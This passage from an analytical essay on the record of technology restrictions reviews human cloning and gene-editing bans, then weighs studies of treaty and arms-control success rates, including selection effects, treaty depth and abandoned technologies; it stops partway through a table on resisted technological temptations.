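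UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and science, tried again when its working group recommended a treaty in 2008. The group withdrew the idea in 2009 and revived it in 2010, and UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011. By then Germany, which had asked for a treaty in 2001, was among the countries content to do without one. A UNESCO committee called for a binding ban again in 2015, but in 2017 Langlois found no sign that anyone had started drafting it.

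The remaining restrictions are national laws, and the best count of them is old. More than 50 countries had banned reproductive cloning by 2007, according to a UN University report described in Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. An earlier article, Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*, put the number at fewer than 30 of 191 countries. The number has probably grown since 2007, but Greely wrote in 2020 that many countries had never banned reproductive cloning.

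One of the largest gaps is in the United States. Members of Congress proposed several bans after Dolly, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, a chapter on American cloning policy. Some states, including California, have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also claimed authority over cloning to produce children. In a letter to the boards that review medical research, it said that anyone who wanted to try would need its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. The FDA's policy is a weaker barrier than a statute because its stated reason for refusing would no longer apply if cloning became safe.

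### False claims and real embryos

Several people announced after 1997 that they would clone a human. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed aliens had told them to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid. The FDA stopped work at their laboratory in West Virginia, so they moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl, Eve, and by 2004 it claimed fourteen cloned children. A DNA test could have confirmed any of these claims, but Clonaid did not allow independent tests.

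Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, seemed much more credible. In 2004 and 2005 he reported in *Science* that he had taken stem cells from cloned human embryos, including eleven sets of cells from only 185 eggs. By the end of 2005 the work had turned out to be fraudulent, and cloned human embryos were in fact still dying after a few divisions.

In 2013, after years of practice on more than 15,000 monkey eggs, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. Other laboratories soon repeated the result. Greely found no sign that Mitalipov or anyone else had tried to start a pregnancy with such an embryo.

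Probably nobody could have cloned a human in the first sixteen years after Dolly, even without the bans, so those years provide almost no evidence about whether the bans worked.

### How often cloning works in monkeys

Monkey cloning is the closest available guide to how human cloning would go. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reported that the team put 79 embryos made with fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers, and that two monkeys survived. GeekWire reported that the team transferred 260 embryos in all, including some made with adult cells, and that the two infants from adult cells lived no more than a few hours.

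The same laboratory then tried rhesus monkeys. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that transferring 484 cloned embryos led to one live birth, and the newborn died within a day. The placentas of the cloned monkeys had grown abnormally. The researchers therefore took the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which form the body, and put them inside the outer layer of a normally fertilised embryo, which forms most of the placenta. This method produced one healthy male, who was still alive more than two years later.

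| Experiment | Cloned embryos | Live births | Survivors | Survivors per embryo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, fetal cells | 79 transferred | 2 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 2018, adult cells | 181 transferred | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024, standard method | 484 transferred | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024, replaced placenta | 113 made, 11 transferred | 1 | 1 | 0.9% of those made |

The new method did much better per embryo transferred, with one survivor from eleven, but one survivor is too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

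Copying a living person, or a child who had died, would require cells taken after birth. In the 2018 experiment, no clones made from adult cells survived. Across both kinds of cell, 63 surrogates had 28 pregnancies, and two infants lived. A doctor who repeated the experiment with women would have to recruit dozens of them and expect most of the pregnancies to end in miscarriage or the death of the newborn.

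Long practice has not made cloning safe in other animals. In *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer*, a study of pig cloning, 18,649 embryos yielded 318 piglets. About a quarter were stillborn, almost a third died soon after birth, and only 97 were healthy. Some of the piglets also carried added genes, which may have caused part of the harm.

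### Why nobody has a cloned child

Law can't be the whole explanation, because many countries have no ban. But a country without a ban may also lack the laboratories, and a cloner would need skilled staff, a large supply of eggs and many surrogates. Clonaid's move to the Bahamas shows that a regulator can drive a project away without ending it. The move isn't evidence that the regulator prevented a birth, since Clonaid probably couldn't have cloned anyone in West Virginia either.

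Professional norms matter because so few people have the skills that cloning requires. Mu-ming Poo, who helped produce the cloned monkeys announced in 2018, said that no barrier remained to cloning primates but that "society will not permit" anyone to extend the work to humans, BioEdge reported. Scientists like him need grants, publication in journals and ethics approval, and could lose all three if they cloned a baby. A wealthy outsider has less to lose but would probably need to hire such a scientist.

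The danger to mother and child is a more basic obstacle, and it underlies much of the law and the norms. Langlois notes that supporters and opponents of cloning mostly agree that attempting it now would be unethical because it is unsafe. A low success rate alone might not have stopped people who badly wanted a cloned child. The British team that developed in vitro fertilisation (IVF) transferred embryos more than a hundred times for its first two births, and infertile couples kept volunteering. But a failed IVF transfer usually meant no pregnancy, whereas cloning often fails late in pregnancy or after birth.

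Demand for cloned children is probably small but not zero. Couples who can't conceive have IVF and donated eggs or sperm. "I think there is no good reason to make [human] clones," Greely said in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*. But people sometimes want things without a good reason, and in 2020 Greely called the lack of attempts "a real mystery". He pointed out that there were still grieving parents, ambitious young scientists and egocentric billionaires, and that companies were already selling cloned dogs.

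Medical demand for cloned embryos also shrank. In 2006 and 2007 researchers learned to turn ordinary skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. This is far simpler than cloning, so fewer laboratories have had a reason to practise cloning human embryos. As a result, fewer people have the skills that reproductive cloning would require.

Danger and low demand are probably the main reasons nobody is known to have cloned a human. The laws may still have helped, because even a small legal risk can deter people who are only mildly interested. They may also have kept cloning dangerous by discouraging attempts, since nobody can make human cloning safe without trying it in women.

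Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If law were the main barrier, we would expect prosecutions, refused applications and clinics moving to countries without bans, but there is little of this apart from Clonaid. If danger were the main barrier, we would expect attempts to begin once monkey cloning becomes reliable, first in countries where they are legal. If they did not, that would suggest norms or low demand. Records of how many people had offered money for a cloned child would measure demand better than an opinion poll, because people can say yes in a poll without paying anything. An anonymous survey of embryologists could show how many had received such offers and refused them.

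### Gene editing, where demand is stronger

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Since 2012 scientists have had CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for doing this. Parents could use editing to spare a child an inherited disease, or perhaps one day to choose traits they like. Greely asks why anyone would settle for cloning a living person when they could try to make an improved version.

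Scientists were calling for a voluntary moratorium on editing eggs, sperm and embryos by January 2016, according to Bio-IT World's *How the World's Governments Have Regulated Human Genome Editing* (2016). In November 2018 the world learned that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos anyway to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born some months later. Other scientists condemned him, partly because doctors already had safer ways to protect the children of fathers with HIV. At the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

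In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium on using heritable gene editing to make babies. They suggested that it last about five years, during which laboratory research could continue. One of them, Paul Berg, had organised the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, which needed only a few laboratories to cooperate. The 2019 moratorium needed the cooperation of governments, which never jointly adopted it.

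Many countries already had rules, though. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 of the 106 countries surveyed. The Center for Genetics and Society reported that none of the countries allowed anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Demand for embryo editing has nevertheless grown. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. That year at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they were working towards editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Both said they would start with laboratory research. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and no company seems to have raised a comparable amount to clone children.

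He Jiankui's experiment shows that disapproval and unclear law won't always stop a determined scientist. But editing is also much easier than cloning, so the experiment doesn't prove that demand made the difference. He needed only a few couples, rather than dozens of surrogates, because an edited embryo is otherwise an ordinary IVF embryo. The start-ups are better evidence of demand, since investors expect customers.

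### Four verdicts on the cloning bans

Dozens of countries ban human cloning, including several with advanced laboratories, but there is no worldwide treaty. The United States relies on state laws and the FDA's claim of authority over cloning.

Everyone appears to have complied with the bans on human cloning, since nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. But a secret attempt that ended in miscarriage could have gone unnoticed, and most people gave up nothing by complying.

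The bans probably had little effect. They had almost none before 2013, because the technique did not yet work in humans. Since then, they may have deterred a few people whom the danger and expense had not already put off.

The bans on reproductive cloning have achieved their aim so far, though it would be harder to prevent if cloning became safe. The UN declaration's main supporters also wanted to stop research cloning, but the declaration has not done so. The American government had pushed for a worldwide ban on both kinds, and eight years after the vote, scientists in Oregon made the first cloned human embryos that yielded stem cells.

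## How often do treaties and weapons bans succeed in larger samples?

Five cases are too few to give a useful success rate, because changing the verdict on any one of them moves the rate by 20 percentage points.

Studies of larger samples of treaties and weapons restrictions have found very different results. In the broadest sample, most kinds of treaty had no measurable effect. In two narrower samples, between 50% and 60% of the agreements succeeded.

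### A review of treaties in every field

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is a review of 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, found by screening 24,096 records. It pools the results of the 82 better-quality studies in a meta-analysis. The review includes 199 estimates of effect and covers 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

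The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the researchers converted each result into a *Z-statistic*, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a fishing treaty is estimated to raise cod stocks by 6%, with a standard error of 3%, its Z is 2. A human rights treaty estimated to free 500 prisoners, with a standard error of 250, also has a Z of 2. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its Z is further from zero than about 2, because chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

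The conversion puts different kinds of outcomes on one scale, but Z measures how confident we can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. A tiny effect in a very large dataset can have a higher Z than a large effect in a small dataset.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports no measurable effect in the other five fields: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and the studies associated it with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face little penalty for ignoring them.

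The researchers also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed able to make treaties more effective. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol fit this pattern, since the convention's yearly declarations are a transparency measure, while the protocol's limits on trade with non-members are closer to enforcement.

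The finding on enforcement is more credible because the researchers planned the comparison in advance. Their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists both policy field and enforcement among the subgroups to examine. But governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, in which case treaties with penalties would do better even if the penalties had no effect.

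Two weaker patterns also appeared. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups of countries tended to have larger effects, perhaps because large groups dilute the text until everyone can accept it. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty fits this account, since France and China stopped testing in the year they signed and the treaty is still not in force. But governments may also sign when they are already changing course, as France was.

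### Why "no measurable effect" doesn't mean "failed"

The title of the 2022 review overstates its evidence. Poirier and Hoffman say more cautiously that many treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did.

This problem is especially bad for weapons because there are so few cases. Suppose ten countries would start secret weapons programmes over thirty years without a treaty, and seven would with one. Preventing three programmes might be very valuable, but a statistician comparing seven with ten would find no significant difference, because chance could easily produce that gap. The same proportional effect would be obvious if the numbers were 700 and 1,000. Trade economists have thousands of yearly trade figures to work with, while researchers who study germ warfare have perhaps two dozen suspected programmes in a century.

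Security treaties have also attracted little of this research. About 70% of the some 90 quantitative studies of treaties that existed by the mid-2010s dealt with finance or human rights. The 2022 review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the main nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, and it has no category for technology bans. The recombinant-DNA moratorium and national cloning laws would not qualify because they are not treaties.

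Some treaties can also work much better than the average for their field. The Montreal Protocol probably had a large effect, even though environmental treaties as a group show none. The review is therefore good evidence against assuming that a treaty works because governments signed it, but poor evidence that any particular weapons ban did nothing.

### The tobacco treaty as a worked example

In 2003 governments adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which promotes policies such as higher taxes, smoke-free workplaces and bans on advertising. Studies of its effect show how researchers evaluate a treaty and how much their results depend on their analytical choices.

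Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, gathered data on cigarette consumption in 71 countries that account for over 95% of the world total. Smoking per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so the researchers estimated how much people would have smoked without the treaty, both by extending the trend from before 2003 and by predicting each country's smoking from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development.

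Neither method showed a significant change in the worldwide decline in smoking. By 2008 adults were smoking about 150 more cigarettes a year than the second method predicted they would have without the treaty, but that prediction had a margin of error of 364 in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with the treaty having reduced smoking by up to 214 cigarettes a year, increased it by up to 514, or had no effect.

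The world average also hid opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have shifted their marketing to countries with weaker rules. If so, the treaty moved some smoking instead of preventing it. Rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, could also explain the increase there.

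Five years later, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*. They looked at the number of smokers under 25 and the number of people aged 45 to 59 who had quit in 170 countries, excluding China, and measured changes from when each country ratified. They estimated that ten years after ratification there were 24 million fewer young smokers than earlier trends implied, with a plausible range of 0.4 million to 47.6 million.

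The two groups also disagree about where the treaty helped. Paraje and colleagues found the largest improvement among young people in low-income countries, where the share who smoked was about 37% below the old trend. In high-income countries, the share was about 12% above the trend, though still falling.

They also found larger improvements in the 23 countries that had raised tobacco taxes substantially. There is good evidence that higher taxes reduce smoking, but it is harder to tell how many of those governments would have raised them without a treaty. A list of successful treaties could include or omit the tobacco convention, depending on which study its compiler cited. Tobacco is also an easy case to evaluate because researchers have decades of sales figures from dozens of countries, whereas nobody has comparable data on secret weapons laboratories.

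### Forty-four attempts to restrict weapons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) surveyed attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They wanted to explain why some restrictions hold and others don't, but one can also calculate a success rate from their summary table.

They call arms control successful when it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use. This standard is easier than the treaty review's because it doesn't require estimating what states would have done otherwise. Their table has 44 rows. Three of these, all ancient Indian rules, have unknown outcomes, and the other 41 divide as follows.

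| Outcome | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Blinding lasers, nuclear weapons on the seabed |
| Generally or largely successful | 9 | Chemical weapons, anti-personnel landmines |
| Mixed | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Collapsed | 3 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles |
| Short-lived | 3 | Size of navies, bombs dropped from balloons |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, bombing of undefended cities |

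The simplest rule is to count a restriction as a success if Scharre and Lamberth call it successful, generally successful or largely successful, even if they note exceptions. This gives 25 successes out of 41 cases with known outcomes, or 61%. The rate would be 57% if the three unknown cases all failed and 64% if they all succeeded.

Other rules give very different rates.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Share of 41 |
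|---|---|---|
| Only rows marked successful | 16 | 39% |
| Also generally or largely successful | 25 | 61% |
| Also mixed | 29 | 71% |
| Also collapsed | 32 | 78% |

The collapsed agreements are the hardest to classify. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences for thirty years before the United States withdrew. The parties had meant it to last indefinitely, so it did not fully achieve its aim, though it would have satisfied someone who wanted only that much restraint. Few old restrictions would count as successes if they had to be permanent. Scharre and Lamberth count the Japanese restriction on firearms as a success, even though it ended after about 250 years.

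Four of the 25 successes were easy cases, banning weapons from Antarctica, space, the moon or the seabed, where armed forces had few or no weapons to give up. Without them, the success rate falls to 21 out of 37, or 57%. Some rows in the full list also overlap, since the Outer Space Treaty accounts for two and biological weapons appear in three.

Only 7 of the 16 restrictions from before 1945 with known outcomes succeeded (44%), compared with 18 of the 25 since (72%). Negotiators may have improved, but the older agreements also had to survive two world wars. Limits on submarine warfare, for instance, collapsed when the fighting started. The later agreements have not faced a war on that scale, so their higher success rate may partly reflect a long peace among the great powers.

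Two of the rows cover restrictions examined earlier, and both restrictions look less successful when examined in detail. Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", but one exception was the vast Soviet programme. They give the nuclear test bans the same rating in a single row, though the bans reduced fallout without stopping the arms race. Treating these two rows as mixed lowers the count to 23 out of 41, or 56%. Two rows are too few to show that the others would also look worse in detail, but they do suggest that a one-line rating can overstate a restriction's success.

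### What has changed since 2022

Several of the successes have weakened since Scharre and Lamberth published their table.

- New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.
- Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, announced that it was suspending its obligations.
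- Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

Moving the three corresponding rows out of the success column leaves 22 successes out of 41, or 54%. If the Biological Weapons Convention and the test bans also count as mixed, 20 remain, or 49%.

This may be too harsh on New START. The parties agreed to a ten-year treaty and extended it by five years, the most it allowed, so it ran its full term. If a restriction only has to last as long as its makers intended, the treaty's expiry isn't a failure. But since it expired, no treaty has capped the two largest nuclear arsenals.

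Few countries have left the landmine treaty, and more than 150 remain. But the countries that left think they may soon need mines to stop an invasion. Finland and Poland kept the ban while it posed little risk to them and left when the risk seemed to grow. The remaining members may be committed to the ban, or they may just not have faced a similar threat.

The table also omits the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Counting it as a failure lowers the success rate from 22 out of 41 to 22 out of 42, or 52%. An update should also count new successes, but no major arms agreement made since 2022 is an obvious one.

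### A century of European arms agreements

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, studied a narrower group of agreements, those since 1918 that limited rivals' conventional (not nuclear, chemical or biological) forces in Europe. Some capped the size of armies or navies. Others kept troops or fortifications out of an area, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic.

Of the 37 agreements on his list with an outcome, he classes 18 (49%) as successes, 10 as failures and 4 as moderate successes or failures. Later events made the other 5 obsolete, including the treaties that limited the forces of Romania and Hungary after the Second World War. Twelve of the 37 were still in effect when he wrote.

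Elsewhere in the thesis he combines related agreements into 22 cases, of which 13 succeeded fully (59%), 5 succeeded partly and 4 failed. This success rate is ten percentage points higher than the one from his longer list, though both cover the same history. One reason is that the longer list records several failures among the peace treaties after the First World War, while the shorter one counts those treaties as a single partial success. Both methods are legitimate, so someone quoting "Lippert's success rate" could choose either figure.

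Lippert scores the 22 cases by how long each agreement lasted, whether countries still implement it, and whether the parties went to war with each other and why. These questions are easier to answer than what would have happened without the agreement, but peace can last for other reasons. Lippert counts the agreements after the Second World War as a full success, while acknowledging that they succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control. The 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia also counts as a full success. Georgia and Russia have not fought another war, but Russian troops still hold Georgian territory.

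Success rates in this sample varied greatly by type of agreement. Nine of the 22 cases limited the forces a country could have anywhere on its territory, and only three of those succeeded fully. Of the other 13 cases, which mostly dealt with particular places, ten succeeded. The overall success rate of 59% may therefore be a poor guide to how often national limits on a technology would succeed.

### Scores for environmental treaties

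Political scientists sometimes score an environmental treaty by dividing the improvement it caused by the largest improvement it could have caused. In the invented CFC example from earlier, production fell from 100 to 1 with a treaty and would have fallen to 60 without one. The treaty therefore caused 59 of a possible 60 points of improvement, a score of 98%. Such scores can measure partial success, which a simple count can't, but they depend on how much production there would have been without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

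Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, used data on six environmental organisations from 2008 to 2018 and found that when the organisations performed better, the countries they served had less fine-particle air pollution. One reviewer objected that states choose which agreements to join and tend to set goals they can reach. Another pointed out that three of the six, including the fund that supports the Montreal Protocol, don't exist mainly to reduce this kind of pollution. The study may show that well-run organisations help, but it doesn't provide a success rate for environmental treaties.

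In a commentary described in Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argue that most environmental treaties have not been effective and that their members hold many meetings with little practical result. This is expert opinion rather than a scored comparison, but it is consistent with the 2022 review, which found no measurable effect.

### Why the results differ so much

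The researchers disagree mainly because they ask different questions. Hoffman and colleagues look for evidence that a treaty changed something. Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states showed restraint, and Lippert asks mostly whether an agreement lasted and the peace held.

Scharre and Lamberth, for instance, count the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed as a success because nobody is known to have put any there. But if no state would have done so anyway, the ban had no effect.

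The findings can therefore all be right. Suppose states comply with 60 out of 100 restrictions, but would have acted the same way without 40 of those 60. The rate of restraint is then 60%, and only 20% of the restrictions caused restraint. A statistical study might detect an effect for only a few of those 20, because the others involve too few countries or events.

The researchers also treat missing evidence differently. If nobody can tell whether a treaty changed behaviour, it adds nothing to the measured effect in a meta-analysis, but it can count as a success in a historical table as long as no serious breach has come to light. When weapons are kept secret, a meta-analysis is likely to miss a treaty's benefits, and a historical table is likely to miss cheating.

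Lippert's list shares only a few agreements with Scharre and Lamberth's, mainly the naval treaties between the world wars and the two big European arms treaties of the late Cold War. Neither source rates any of these as a full success, and Lippert classes the two London naval treaties of the 1930s as outright failures. Most of the gap between their overall success rates comes from the other agreements each one includes.

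### Proposals that never became agreements

Nearly all these rates leave out proposed restrictions that governments never adopted. Scharre and Lamberth include the 1921–22 attempt to ban submarines, though no treaty banning them ever took effect. But their table omits the inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States rejected in 2001. None of these samples would include the proposed UN treaty against human cloning or the UN plastics treaty, on which talks collapsed for a second time in August 2025.

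Calculating how often arms control agreements are adopted requires counting all those that were proposed. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* uses a dataset of every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with the dates, if any, when states signed it and it entered into force. Entry into force is an imperfect measure of adoption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would count as a failure, though all five original nuclear powers have signed it and stopped testing. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would count as a success, though it binds no nuclear power.

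Even if half of all proposed restrictions took effect and 60% of those succeeded, only 30% of proposals would succeed. An international treaty to halt advanced AI is still a proposal, so in this example the starting estimate of its chance of success would be 30% rather than 60%.

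## How does the choice of cases distort the success rate?

Leaving out proposals that governments never adopted makes the success rate too high for anyone trying to predict how a new proposal will fare. Among the agreements that remain, governments chose which ones to join and how much to promise, and both choices tend to raise the rate. But people forget technologies that nobody built, and leaving those out lowers the rate.

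### Treaties that attract the willing

Britain and the United States had given up germ weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and both then joined it. A count of compliant members therefore includes two whose behaviour the treaty hardly changed. Political scientists call it *screening* when the states that join a treaty are the ones that would have behaved well anyway. A treaty *constrains* its members if they behave better than they would have outside it.

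The most careful argument about screening concerns international payments, where researchers have far more data than on weapons. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty, a country promises not to restrict ordinary payments abroad, such as an importer's payment to a foreign supplier. In 2000 Beth Simmons estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

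Von Stein (2005) replied to this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, comparing the problem to a badly designed drug trial. If people decide whether to take a drug, those who take it differ from those who refuse, so comparing their health afterwards won't show what the drug did.

The IMF usually urged a country to sign Article VIII only after it had removed most of its restrictions. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories imposed restrictions in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the improvement came before countries signed. Among eventual signatories, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed.

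Some reasons for signing don't appear in any dataset, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. To allow for them, von Stein modelled the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, and let the unmeasured influences on the two be correlated. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that made countries more likely to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. The estimated effect of signing fell to about 13 points, and she concluded that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

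Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both select governments already inclined to comply and constrain them once they join. Someone who publicly pledges to stop smoking probably wanted to stop already, but the pledge may still help in a weak moment. They also argued that a treaty may improve behaviour before signing, if governments reform their policies in order to join. Von Stein had anticipated this second argument, noting that restrictions gradually returned about two years after signature, which would be odd if governments had reformed to protect their reputations.

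The two sides also disagreed about the statistics. Simmons and Hopkins found that allowing for unmeasured selection reduced the estimate only from 16 points to 13. Most of the total drop, from 27 points to 13, came from other changes to the model, especially a different way of handling the time since a country's last restriction.

They then tried *matching*, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same beforehand. Of the 66 countries that signed, they could match between 42 and 47 with countries that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years, similar economies, and similar signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, with a margin of error from 4 to 43 points.

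| Comparison | How much less often signatories restricted payments |
|---|---|
| Raw shares in von Stein's data | 50 points |
| Simmons's original model | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein's model | About 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins's matched pairs | 24 points |

These estimates don't measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that signing accounts for between a quarter and a half of the raw gap. The matched signatories were also unusual, because restrictions among them had barely fallen before they signed, from 70.5% to 65.9%. The matched estimate therefore leaves out much of the early reform that made von Stein suspicious.

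Screening inflates counts of compliance the most, so it is a bigger problem for Scharre and Lamberth's table of weapons restrictions than for the 2022 review of treaties' measured effects.

### Easy promises

Governments choose what a treaty demands as well as whether to join it, so a high compliance rate may only show that the treaty demanded little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

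Some scholars found that states generally keep their treaties even though they are hardly ever punished for breaking them, and inferred that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues agree that states generally comply, but reject the inference. They define a treaty's *depth* as how much it changes states' behaviour from what they would have done without it. If most treaties are shallow, states have little to gain by cheating, so we would expect good compliance even without enforcement.

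In one example, two countries each charge 100% tariffs and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from secretly keeping tariffs high rises faster than the gain from the deal. A 5% cut holds if each country knows that cheating will bring two rounds of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but under a wide range of assumptions, deeper commitments need stronger penalties.

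The United States and the Soviet Union could have complied fully with two of their arms control agreements without changing much. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The next agreement, SALT II, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, which was close to what both sides had planned.

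Some treaties of the late Cold War were deeper. The START agreement cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30% and their warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count it because the Soviet Union was collapsing. They say that comparing the cuts with earlier Soviet plans is like crediting NATO with the difference between Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War. Their example of a treaty that was deep when states signed it is the naval limits agreed in Washington after the First World War, which several countries broke. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

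They also class the ozone treaty as shallow, a judgement from 1996 that looks weaker now that the phase-out is nearly complete.

A treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which can't be observed, so Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signing, or the trend before it, as a rough substitute. A shallow treaty can also become deep later, as the landmine ban did for Finland.

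Shallow agreements therefore raise the success rate, which makes it less useful for predicting whether a demanding agreement will hold. If 60% of mostly easy promises hold, the rate is probably lower for promises that require powerful states to give up something they badly want.

### Technologies that nobody built

The opposite distortion arises because people are more likely to remember technologies that were built than those that were cancelled. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that this leads us to underestimate how often people have held back.

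His long list includes some strange cases. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material meant to poison an area. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Engineers abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, and a Soviet committee stopped an early national computer network. In England, people avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

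Maas thinks even this list may be too short, since it contains only cases that left public records. Historians can also misread the cases they find, because once a state has dropped a powerful technology, it is easy to assume that the technology would never have worked.

However, he finds only "a few cases" in which restraint reflected real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Some governments thought a technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Others stopped because of political instability, bureaucratic infighting or diplomatic bargaining.

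This caveat makes the list much less useful for estimating a success rate. A nuclear aircraft that engineers dropped because it was dangerous and expensive is a case of restraint, but not necessarily of a restriction that worked. A success rate also has to count the technologies that people worried about and then built, which a list of abandoned technologies omits. Maas does give a total for nuclear weapons, of 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Ten countries have built a bomb, counting South Africa, so roughly 70% of the programmes never produced one. This is good evidence that states don't always build what they can, but little evidence of why they stopped.

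The success of sanctions can be just as hard to see. According to a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, leaders who expect sanctions may never start a weapons programme. Governments then impose sanctions mostly on the most stubborn countries, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has tried to separate restraint from lack of interest. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The researchers collect candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. They then pick promising ones and answer a standard set of questions about each, including how much value people gave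 up and why.

Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* sets out with rough estimates.

| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition and political decisions |
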